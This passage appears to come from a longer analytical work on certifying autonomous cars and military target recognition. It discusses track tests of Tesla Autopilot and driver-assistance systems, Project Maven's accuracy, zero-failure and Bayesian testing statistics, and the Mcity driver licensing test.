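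For the main test, the researchers painted lane lines on a straight section of a closed track. The lines stopped shortly before two sharp curves of about 120 and 190 degrees. Each car drove the course ten times at 35 mph under Autopilot while the driver ignored every prompt to take over. According to Tesla's documentation, a car should prompt the driver within 0.4 seconds of losing the lane lines, or about 20 feet at that speed. The researchers measured how far into the curves each car was when it gave its first prompt.

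| Distance into the curves at first alert | Time at 35 mph | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 to 172 feet | 0.8 to 3.4 s | 0 runs | 5 runs | 0 runs |
| 610 to 768 feet | 12 to 15 s | 9 runs | 0 runs | 6 runs |
| 1,240 to 1,255 feet | 24 s | 1 run | 5 runs | 4 runs |

In 30 supposedly identical runs, the first alert came anywhere from 43 to 1,255 feet into the curves, and the distances fell into three clusters. The second alert followed after 10 seconds and the third about 5 seconds later, as Tesla specifies, except in one run where Car 2 skipped a stage. This timed sequence looks like automation in the sense of fixed rules. Nearly all the variation was in the first alert, which depended on how the car interpreted an unmarked road.

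None of the cars left the track. All 30 runs ended with the car stopping safely by itself.

Bauchwitz and Cummings thought the sun might have contributed to the variation, but their evidence is weak. They estimated brightness from the sky in their own dashboard video and worked out the sun's compass direction from the date and time. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the sky averaged 178 in the five runs with very early alerts and 163 in the others. If brightness and early alerts were unrelated, a difference at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.06), which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

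The p-value of 0.08 for sun angle came from an analysis of how well it predicted the measured brightness. When the researchers used both sun angle and brightness to predict the position of the alert, brightness again came close to the cut-off for statistical significance, but sun angle did not.

Two other tests on the same track gave even less support. In one, a driver using only cruise control nudged the car towards the edge of the road, and brightness had no detectable link to whether the car reacted (p = 0.96). In the other, which simulated a construction site, sun angle predicted how bright the sky looked (p = 0.03), as expected, but brightness had no detectable link to whether the car sounded an alert (p = 0.43).

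The study's design could hardly have isolated the effect of sunlight anyway. Each car did its track runs on a different day, one mostly cloudy and the other two fair. The cars ran different software versions at various points in the study, and Car 2 also had a newer computer chip and all-wheel drive. All five of the earliest alerts came from Car 2, so comparing bright runs with dim ones largely means comparing Car 2 with the other cars. The thirty runs contain only three combinations of car, day and software. The brightness figures also came from a camera that adjusted its own exposure, which hides some of the variation in light, and Autopilot used different cameras.

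The evidence of inconsistency holds despite these objections, mostly because of Car 2. On one day at the track, with the same software throughout, it issued an alert five times within the first 172 feet and five times only after 1,240 feet. Differences between cars or software versions can't explain that. The sun's movement might, and so might fast charging. Car 2 had charged about an hour before the track runs, and its owner said that on earlier software it had behaved oddly for an hour or two after charging. A certifier who tested Car 2 once would have recorded an alert either within about three seconds or after 24, and could not have known that the other result was just as likely.

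The cars also had trouble with different tasks than people would. At the mock construction site, Cars 1 and 3 steered around a row of traffic cones in all ten runs, and Car 2 did so in none. In half of the 28 valid runs in which a car drifted out of its lane, it neither warned the driver nor steered back, although its settings called for both. An attentive driver would find either task easier than two hairpin curves with no lane lines. A certifier who started with the situations people find hardest would have passed all three cars on the curves and might not have tested lane drift.

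### Testing the sun directly

In a follow-up study from the same laboratory, *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) addressed several of these weaknesses. They tested three cars of each of two 2021 models, labelled A and B. The cars drove a stretch of east-west highway 240 times. The sun was more than 40 degrees above the horizon in half of the runs and between 4 and 20 degrees above it in the other half. This time the cameras had fixed exposure, and a separate sensor outside the car measured the light.

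The researchers counted how often each car prompted the driver to put a hand on the wheel. They found no connection between these prompts and the sun for Model A (p = 0.93), but a very strong one for Model B (p < 0.00001). They suggested that Model B might detect the higher risk under a low sun and alert its driver more often.

Model B's alerts could have come from a simple timer, with no effect from the sun. The car issued 292 standard alerts with the sun high and 317 with the sun low, an increase of only 9%, but the share issued while the sun was in view through the windshield rose from 15% to 38%. A low sun is in view more of the time, so more alerts from a timer would coincide with it. Model B's alerts did come about every 34 seconds, with a standard deviation of just 2 seconds. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many minutes each car drove with the sun in view.

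Model A's results are weak evidence against the timer explanation. When the sun was low, it should have been in view more often for those cars too, yet the share of alerts rose only from 20% to 21%. But those shares are based on only 24 and 28 alerts. A reminder to hold the wheel also isn't a perception failure, so even a clear effect would not have shown that glare impaired the cars' perception.

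The same six cars were also tested with an inflatable pedestrian, dressed in a shirt and jeans, on a track in bright sun with the lane lines either clean or badly degraded. Model B's screen displayed a pedestrian in 122 of 123 runs, and the car braked in 103. One of the three Model B cars detected the dummy late, which left it roughly 100 feet less to stop in than the other two had. Two of the cars detected the dummy slightly earlier in its crossing when the lines were degraded, even though degraded lines should make a scene harder to interpret.

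Three times, a Model B car accelerated with the dummy ahead, but it never hit the dummy. The lines were clean all three times. This pattern is surprising, but it would occur by chance about one time in eight if the lines made no difference.

Model A gave no sign of detecting the dummy in 120 runs, and Cummings and colleagues concluded that it never did. They may be right, but a car that had detected the dummy and correctly predicted a near miss might have looked the same from the driver's seat. They had timed the dummy to be just clear of the car's path even if the car didn't brake, and their description of Model A's display mentions the car and the lane markings but not pedestrians.

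### Rain, dirt and more than one sensor

Tests of weather have produced clearer results than tests of sunlight. AAA tested four popular 2020 crossovers, from Buick, Hyundai, Toyota and Volkswagen, in simulated rain on a closed course. The lane-keeping systems let the cars cross a lane marker in 69% of the rain runs. When a stationary dummy car was in the lane, the automatic brakes failed to prevent a collision in 17% of rain runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph.

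The researchers also applied a pattern of bugs and dirt to the windshields, which made little difference to lane keeping and caused no collisions at either speed. Few people would have predicted that dirt would matter so much less than rain, so both are worth testing. AAA points out that most published evaluations use ideal conditions because the tests are easier to repeat.

Lane keeping relies on cameras, while automatic braking can also use radar. This might be one reason the braking systems coped better, but the two tasks are too different for the figures to prove it. A stronger reason to combine sensors is that radar can detect an obstacle hidden from the camera by sun glare, while the camera can read lane lines that radar can't detect. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by Combs and colleagues that pedestrian detection based on vision alone might prevent only 30% of preventable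 pedestrian deaths. Some manufacturers, including Tesla, nevertheless depend entirely on cameras. American regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in glare and fog.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how often both fail at the same time. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. But suppose each misses 15% of pedestrians in heavy rain, which accounts for 5% of encounters, and misses far fewer in the dry, so its overall rate is still one in 100. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both will miss the same pedestrian about 11 times in 10,000. The second sensor still helps a lot, but a certifier who multiplied the two average miss rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

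Adding more sensors does not solve the recognition problem either. The Uber car in Tempe had three kinds, and its software still failed to classify the woman consistently.

None of these car tests put human drivers through the same glare or rain, so they can't show whether the machines did worse than people would have. An attentive driver would probably stay in lane in rain that sent the test cars over the line 69% of the time, but that is a guess. Hu and colleagues didn't have to guess, because they showed their degraded photographs to people as well as to software. A system that fails in the rain may still leave a driver better off than having no system. AAA cites an insurance industry finding that cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking had 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without them, presumably in all sorts of weather.

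### Tanks in snow, missiles from above

In February 2024 Bloomberg published a comparison between people and a military image recognition system, Project Maven, which searches drone and satellite imagery for objects. According to Nordot's account of the figures, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's score fell to 30%. The system was in active use at the time. Bloomberg's *The AI warfare era* (2024) reports that in the preceding weeks Maven's algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and ships in the Red Sea, and had helped narrow down targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria.

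Snow changes the background, covers part of a vehicle and softens its outline. It probably also differed from the data Maven was trained on. The programme began in the deserts of the American campaigns after 2001 and has since spread as far as the South China Sea, as the journalist Katrina Manson discussed with The Wire China. The like-for-like comparison is between the soldiers' 84% and Maven's 60%. Comparing 84% with Maven's 30% in snow overstates the machine's disadvantage, because the soldiers probably also scored below 84% in snow.

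Earlier reports on Maven seem to contradict one another. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts its accuracy at about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, says special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. During a later live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, yet more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

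Both figures could be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose some drone footage contains 100 vehicles. Software that finds 80 of them has found 80%. If it also marks 90 rocks and sheds as vehicles, then 90 of its 170 detections, or 53%, are false. Missed vehicles could leave an enemy undetected, while false detections could endanger people near the rocks and sheds. A certificate would have to state both rates, but the 60% and 84% figures don't include a false detection rate for either the software or the soldiers.

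Maven's current accuracy may well be higher. Kraus writes that every branch of the US armed forces now uses it, and that it reportedly supported operations against Iran in 2026. He notes that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, which makes it hard for outsiders to get newer test results. Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, says that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects "at scale, but not necessarily in accuracy". A machine less accurate than an analyst may still be worth having if it can search a thousand images while the analyst looks at one, and if a person checks what it finds. No one would make that check before an autonomous weapon fired.

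The 2024 figures don't fit the general claim, which one of Maven's team members made to Manson, that "the machine can't be worse than a human". He also told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a friendly-fire shot he witnessed in 2011, and he may be right about that shot.

An experimental US Air Force target recogniser did much worse when the view changed, according to a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021 (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The software worked well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time.

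The experiment changed the sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle all at once, though Defense One calls this a subtle tweak. The results therefore can't show how much the angle alone hurt performance. The angle probably mattered, because a missile's outline from the side is quite different from its outline from above.

Simpson was more worried about the software's confidence. Networks typically attach a score to each label, which users tend to read as the chance that the label is right. Here the software was, in his words, "confidently wrong", with scores that implied it was right 90% of the time. An officer who relied on those scores for 100 identifications would expect about 10 errors and get about 75. Having the weapon hold fire, or ask a person, whenever its confidence is low would fail in this case, because the scores came from the same training that had left out the overhead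 view. A certifier would need to check both the labels and the confidence scores under conditions that the training data did not cover.

Simpson blamed the training data. Car makers with the same problem would collect more, but this is much harder for weapon developers. Anyone can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side and in all weathers, whereas Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce and many were taken from the same vantage point. Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon also lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be.

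Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic data, which are images they generate from real ones. With a good three-dimensional model of a missile launcher, they can show it from any angle, at any hour and under any depth of snow. Synthetic images may well improve the software, but they are less useful for proving that it works. To check that an artificial overhead view matches the real one, researchers need real overhead pictures, and they made synthetic images because they had too few of those.

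## How much testing the statistics demand

A certifier could count how often the machine fails under realistic conditions, without examining how its perception works. This requires no written definition of a pedestrian and no theory of neural networks, but it does require many trials, and a short calculation shows how many.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A machine that fails one time in 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials, so a clean record of that length proves little. For a clean record to have at most a 5% chance of coming from a machine that bad, the tester needs

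(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the required n is about 3/p. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied this rule to cars by treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule requires a driverless fleet to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. The human rate for the first half of 2026 was lower, at 1.02, which raises the required distance to 294 million miles.

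The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles. Either percentage is how often the test would fail a car exactly as dangerous as the average driver. Such a car would pass the 275-million-mile test 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

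Cars safer than human drivers can also fail the test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A regulator could allow one death, but would then have to require about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars would have to drive to answer more ambitious questions:

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
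|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than humans', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate is about human | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than humans', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances grow because chance makes any count of rare events vary by roughly its square root. To measure a death rate to within 20%, a fleet has to record about 96 deaths. Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, over which the fleet would be expected to have 99 deaths and human drivers 124. With that gap, a fleet that is truly 20% safer would pass four times out of five. By the same formula, a 10% improvement, the margin that RAND's later work popularised, would take 51 billion miles to demonstrate, and a 5% improvement 215 billion.

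Even these figures assume that the human rate is known exactly, which it isn't. American drivers together cover 11 billion miles in about thirty hours, so a widely used driverless system could gather the evidence quickly. But it would have to be deployed first, and the evidence was meant to justify deploying it.

### Fifty-nine firings

Weapons requirements are usually less extreme, so they take fewer tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon works at least 95% of the time takes 59 flawless firings. Showing 99% reliability with the same confidence takes 299. If one firing fails, the totals rise to 93 and 473. A military might manage 59 firings of an expensive missile, but 299 would be difficult.

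The tester's definition of failure determines what those firings prove. Fifty-nine hits on enemy tanks on an empty range don't show whether the weapon would avoid hitting a bus. That takes separate trials with friendly and civilian objects, where 99% may be far too low. In the earlier example, 99 aircraft in 100 are friendly and the shooter recognises 95% of hostile ones. Even if it misidentified only 1% of friendly aircraft, about half of those it fired at would be friendly. To keep that share below 5%, it could misidentify only about one friendly aircraft in 2,000, and proving this would take about 5,900 encounters with friendly aircraft without a mistake. The trials wouldn't require live missiles, but somebody would have to supply that many realistic encounters.

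### What the rule takes for granted

The arithmetic is simple because it assumes that all trials are alike and independent. Suppose a weapon is fired 60 times without a failure, in six sessions of ten shots, and its success depends entirely on the light that day. The ten shots in each session then count as one trial, so the tester has six trials instead of 60, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5% to 39%. The Tesla runs on unmarked curves had the same weakness. Cars in a driverless fleet also share software, so a fault that appears in fog could cause many of them to crash on the same morning.

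The trials also have to resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can crash often at one site and rarely at another. Suppose a driverless car's death rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles by day and 5 at night. If 5% of test miles are at night, the overall rate is 0.44, well below the human rate. If customers do 25% of their driving at night, the rate is 1.4, which is above the human rate. A longer test with the same share of night miles would make the 0.44 estimate more precise but would not correct for the customers' extra night driving.

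Finally, the machine has to stay the same throughout the test. Developers usually update driverless cars while they test them, and strictly, each significant update sets the count back to zero. This applies even when the update fixes a known fault because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure that the fix caused.

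### Can the trend replace the count?

Since most updates are improvements, an engineer might try to extrapolate from past progress. Software reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to the intervals between failures during debugging to predict how long the program will run before it fails again.

Littlewood and Strigini applied a reliability growth model to a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and after the 130th it was 1,054. Reliability had improved 3.6-fold, but total testing time had risen almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

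Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) with aircraft in mind. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or about one in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure at that rate would take one test unit 1.1 million years, and 10,000 units running together 114 years. They then tried to shorten the testing with a growth model, which projects how reliability improves as bugs are removed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that rapid progress continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

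Driverless cars produce more plentiful data in the form of disengagements, when the system or a supervising driver ends autonomous driving. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements to forecast later ones. In a follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to judge safety. Disengagements depend partly on the supervising driver, who may intervene too readily at first and too rarely once the car seems competent. Steady improvement over fifty updates also doesn't show that the fifty-first is an improvement. If that update made the car much worse, the forecast would stay the same until the car failed.

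Disengagement rates don't always fall. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, separated Waymo's disengagements by cause. In one group of test cars, disengagements due to software discrepancies became much rarer after about six months. Those due to perception showed no such improvement, and they became more frequent per mile in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles.

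### How far the old limits reach

Butler and Finelli also considered reducing the testing needed by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, because programmers find the same problems difficult. Multiplying the miss rates of a camera and a lidar can mislead in the same way, since it also assumes independence, and showing that failures are independent takes as long as testing the whole system.

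Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no solution existed "for the validation of ultra-high dependability in systems relying on complex software". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Human driving is not ultra-reliable in this sense, though. Butler and Finelli reserve the word "ultrareliability" for less than one failure in 10 million hours. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in 3.7 million hours, and their aircraft requirement is about 2,700 times stricter. Driving 275 million miles at that speed would take 11 million hours, which is too much for a small test fleet but far less than 114 years with 10,000 machines. A weapon that has to work 99 times in 100 is even further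 from the levels of reliability that the 1993 papers described as untestable.

So the old results don't support Cummings's claim, read literally, that no method exists for any such system. Ashmore, writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier conclusion but objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. What a tester can prove depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Faster computers have made enormous simulated tests feasible, they add, but it is then uncertain whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

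### Giving credit for earlier evidence

By the time developers test a driverless car on the road, they have simulated it, inspected parts of it and probably built in emergency systems. The zero-failure rule doesn't account for any of this work, but Bayesian statistics can. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test, and revises it using the results.

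A Bayesian calculation normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. No assessor has evidence that detailed, so many pick a convenient curve. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion can depend more on the shape of that curve than on the test results.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what he or she can defend. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed, this is mainly a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' goal, ε. Many different priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that the failure rate is at most p. If n miles pass without a failure, the worst case is that every good design only just meets the goal and every bad one only just misses p. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

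θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A thousand imaginary car designs can illustrate the formula. Suppose the claim is human-level safety, the goal is to be 100 times safer than that, and the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the goal has been met. In the worst case, 900 designs exactly meet the goal and 100 are very slightly worse than human drivers. If each design drives 69 million miles, about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones will have had no deaths. Of these 940 designs, 95% are good. The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles rather than 275 million.

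With a prior of 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. At 50% it is about 273 million, close to the ordinary rule. At 95% it is zero, because the assessor was already as confident as the test requires. The same formula works for weapons. If a weapon must be 95% reliable, the goal is 99.9% and the prior is 90%, then 15 flawless firings are enough, compared with 59 under the ordinary rule.

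The reduction in mileage comes from the evidence behind the prior, not from Bayesian arithmetic itself. Zhao and colleagues found that a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives practically the same mileage as RAND's method. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving.

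A single death during testing raises the mileage a conservative assessor requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a good car is almost perfect, with as little as one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be so unlikely in such a car that it is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. If they assumed instead that a good car exactly meets the goal, about 500 million miles would be enough. An assessor would also have to defend this choice of assumption, which changes the required mileage about threefold.

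### What an update costs

The same approach can replace the strict rule that an update resets the count to zero. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is at least as safe. If the assessor is certain, the old miles count in full and no more are needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, to support the claim of human-level safety, the new version has to drive about 19 million miles without a death if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

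RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would need ten months to drive the 19 million miles. If the developer issued a significant update every month, each one would arrive before the fleet had finished testing the last. The 170 million miles are more than the old version needed, because the old version started with a 90% chance of being 100 times safer than people, while the new one starts with only an 80% chance of being no worse than the old.

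A longer record for the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. A very clean record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, and a new version could fall short of that in many ways. In the worst case the method must consider, the remaining doubt is about the possibility that the old car was excellent and the new one is poor, and only miles driven in the new one can remove that doubt.

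Moving the car to another city has the same effect as changing its software. The calculation requires the probability that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, which can't be estimated from miles driven in the old city.

### Where the 90% comes from

The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify a prior such as 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems that, having passed similar checks, turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. The assessor should lower that share somewhat for caution, and can raise it again after simulated driving without failures.

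Driverless cars have little of that history, and older industries have also kept poor records. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that after decades of formal proofs about software, nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Zhao and colleagues put more hope in simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can write a full specification for such a subsystem and check the code against it. This seems the most promising source of a strong prior, but the subsystem still has to act at the right time. In Tempe, a braking system that relied on the car's main perception software would have shared its errors. One with its own radar might have done better, but someone would then have to show that the two systems don't fail together. Retraining the main system can also change which failures the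 subsystem has to catch, so the subsystem's record may not carry over either.

A co-author of this research wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a late-2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Two honest experts with priors of 10% and 90% could look at the same 100 million clean miles and disagree about whether to license the car, though they could at least use the formula to see what they disagree about.

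### Counting smaller crashes

A simpler reply to RAND is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, answered within days that crashes might be the more important measure. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which stop most crashes from becoming fatal. He used RAND's own graph to estimate that the test would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

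Jäger and colleagues worked this out for San Francisco, where researchers had recorded human ride-hail drivers over 5.6 million miles on the same kinds of street. Those drivers had a crash of some kind every 15,400 miles, and Jäger and colleagues assumed that they were at fault in half of them. To match them under the zero-failure rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive 92,355 miles without causing a crash. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, the distance is about 510,000 miles. Jäger and colleagues could not calculate a distance for fatal crashes, because the human data didn't include the number of deaths.

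These distances are short enough for anyone to drive, so a certifier can test crash rates before wide deployment. How well those rates can be used to estimate deaths depends on the share of crashes that are fatal, which was about one in 170 police-recorded crashes in American traffic in 2024. Bishop's argument requires that share to stay roughly the same when a computer drives. He gives a reason for thinking it will, but no data.

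The share of crashes that are fatal could well change when a computer drives. Human drivers have many of their minor crashes in slow traffic, through inattention, and many of their fatal ones at high speed, while drunk or on rural roads. A computer that isn't distracted by a phone might eliminate most minor crashes and still fail to recognise someone crossing a dark road. If it cut crashes by 80% but one in 30 of the remaining crashes was fatal, deaths per mile would rise by 13%. The crash record might instead understate how many lives the computer saves, since it doesn't drink and can be made to obey speed limits.

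By the zero-failure rule, a certifier would need about 510 crashes without a death to show directly that no more than one crash in 170 is fatal. American traffic produces that many police-recorded crashes in roughly 270 million miles, almost exactly the distance that counting crashes instead of deaths was supposed to avoid. A safer fleet would have to drive further. Injury crashes are a better guide than scrapes because they are closer to fatal ones in speed and force. A certifier could also record the impact speed in each crash and estimate from human crash data how likely that crash was to kill someone. This would use far more of the information in each crash, but it would still miss any kind of fatal crash that had not yet happened in milder form.

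## Staged tests on tracks and in simulation

Dangerous situations are so rare in traffic that a certifier may prefer to stage them. Human drivers are already licensed in a similar way, after perhaps half an hour on the road with an examiner, and may then drive for the next fifty years.

That half-hour test is almost useless for estimating how often a driver crashes. The average American vehicle covers about 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes. A driver who crashed 100 times as often would do so about every 3,000 miles, and would still complete a 20-mile test without a crash more than 99% of the time.

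### Why a short test works for people

A half-hour driving test works because the examiner already knows a lot about the candidate or, in Bayesian terms, starts with a strong prior. Anyone old enough to apply has spent years recognising people, animals and vehicles in every kind of light, knows that a child may follow a ball into the street, and is afraid of getting hurt. The examiner only has to check what is new, mainly handling the car and obeying the rules of the road. A machine could make the same turns and stops without any of the abilities the examiner takes for granted in a person, so the same test supports a much weaker conclusion about it.

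Even for people, the law doesn't rely on a driving test alone. Koopman notes in *A Driver Test for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that a 12-year-old who drives brilliantly still can't get a licence. He sees the minimum age as a proxy for maturity, which includes noticing when something is wrong, improvising, and allowing for other drivers' mistakes. He suggests that a rigorous engineering process could be the equivalent proxy for a machine, and he wants evidence of that process before anyone tests the machine's driving skill.

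Many places give new drivers a restricted licence and lift the restrictions as they gain experience. The University of Michigan's transportation research institute, UMTRI (2015), argued that this reasoning fails for a driverless car, which either has the hardware and software for a situation or does not, and experience elsewhere won't change that. This is slightly too strong for learned functions, since retraining on one kind of scene can improve performance on another, but the retrained car is then a new version that nobody has tested. The institute did see a use for provisional licences that exclude conditions such as snow and night driving, which amounts to licensing a car for an operational design domain.

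*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. That may well be true, but people would trust the exam because they know what passing it shows about a person, and it shows much less about a machine.

A driving test could be used just to screen out dangerous cars. In October 2024 Henry Liu, who runs Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town for testing driverless cars, called for a national driver's test for them. He wanted it to cover left turns without a green arrow, stop signs and small pedestrians (Krisher, 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*). Liu conceded that no test could prevent all crashes, but thought that one would keep the worst machines off the road. A test could do this even if passing it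 proved little, because a car that runs over a dummy child in good conditions has a serious fault whatever its other strengths.

### Fourteen scenarios at Mcity

Liu's group has since built a test of this kind. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two parts. The first, the Driver Licensing Test, has 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. These scenarios correspond to the crash types that make up 71.5% of urban crashes.

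Each scenario contains dozens of cases based on recordings of human driving. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 examples from a public dataset, worked out how hard the car under test would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared that with how hard human drivers had braked. They left out cases that needed almost no braking and cases beyond anything a human driver had managed. The hardest remaining cases require harder braking than 99% of the recorded drivers used.

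They ran the test on Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use, in a simulated copy of Mcity. The software passed 6 of the 14 scenarios.

| Scenario | Cases | Cases failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 26 |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 14 |
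| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |
| All 14 scenarios | 723 | 224 |

In seven of the eight failed scenarios, another road user moved into Autoware's path. Autoware stopped for every pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere, which Uber's designers had not planned for in Tempe. In one of these cases, the pedestrian started 14.7 metres ahead, a starting position the researchers rated as low risk. Autoware braked late, and never harder than 2.5 m/s², about a third of the maximum braking in the UN's fixed-threshold driver model.

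The researchers ran every case three times, for a total of 2,169 runs, and a single collision in any run fails the whole test. A driver who avoided a collision in 99.9% of runs would still fail the test almost nine times out of ten. Requiring zero collisions may therefore set a higher standard than human performance, or a lower one if the cases are easy for people. To find out, a certifier would have to put human drivers through the same cases.

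The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software on the real track. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms, in five cases each at about 20 mph, and the Tesla passed all ten. Unlike Autoware in simulation, the Tesla had to detect the obstacles with its own cameras. Liu and colleagues rightly present these runs as a demonstration, since under the zero-failure rule ten passes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

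### One crash every 330 miles

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, tests the software on whole trips. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, with intersections, roundabouts and randomly varying traffic. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or one crash every 330 miles. Michigan drivers crash about once every 330,000 miles, so Autoware's crash rate was about 1,000 times theirs.

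Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave its planner the exact position of every object, so none of these crashes came from perception errors. The software would almost certainly have done no better with real cameras and lidar, so the bad result is convincing. A good result would have been much less convincing, because the test left out perception, the part of the system that failed in Tempe.

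The size of the gap also makes the result easier to trust. Even if the simulator exaggerated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, the software would still be 100 times worse than people. But certifying a car that is 20% safer than people requires a simulator accurate to within a few per cent, so a simulator that is good enough to reject a bad car could still be useless for approving a good one.

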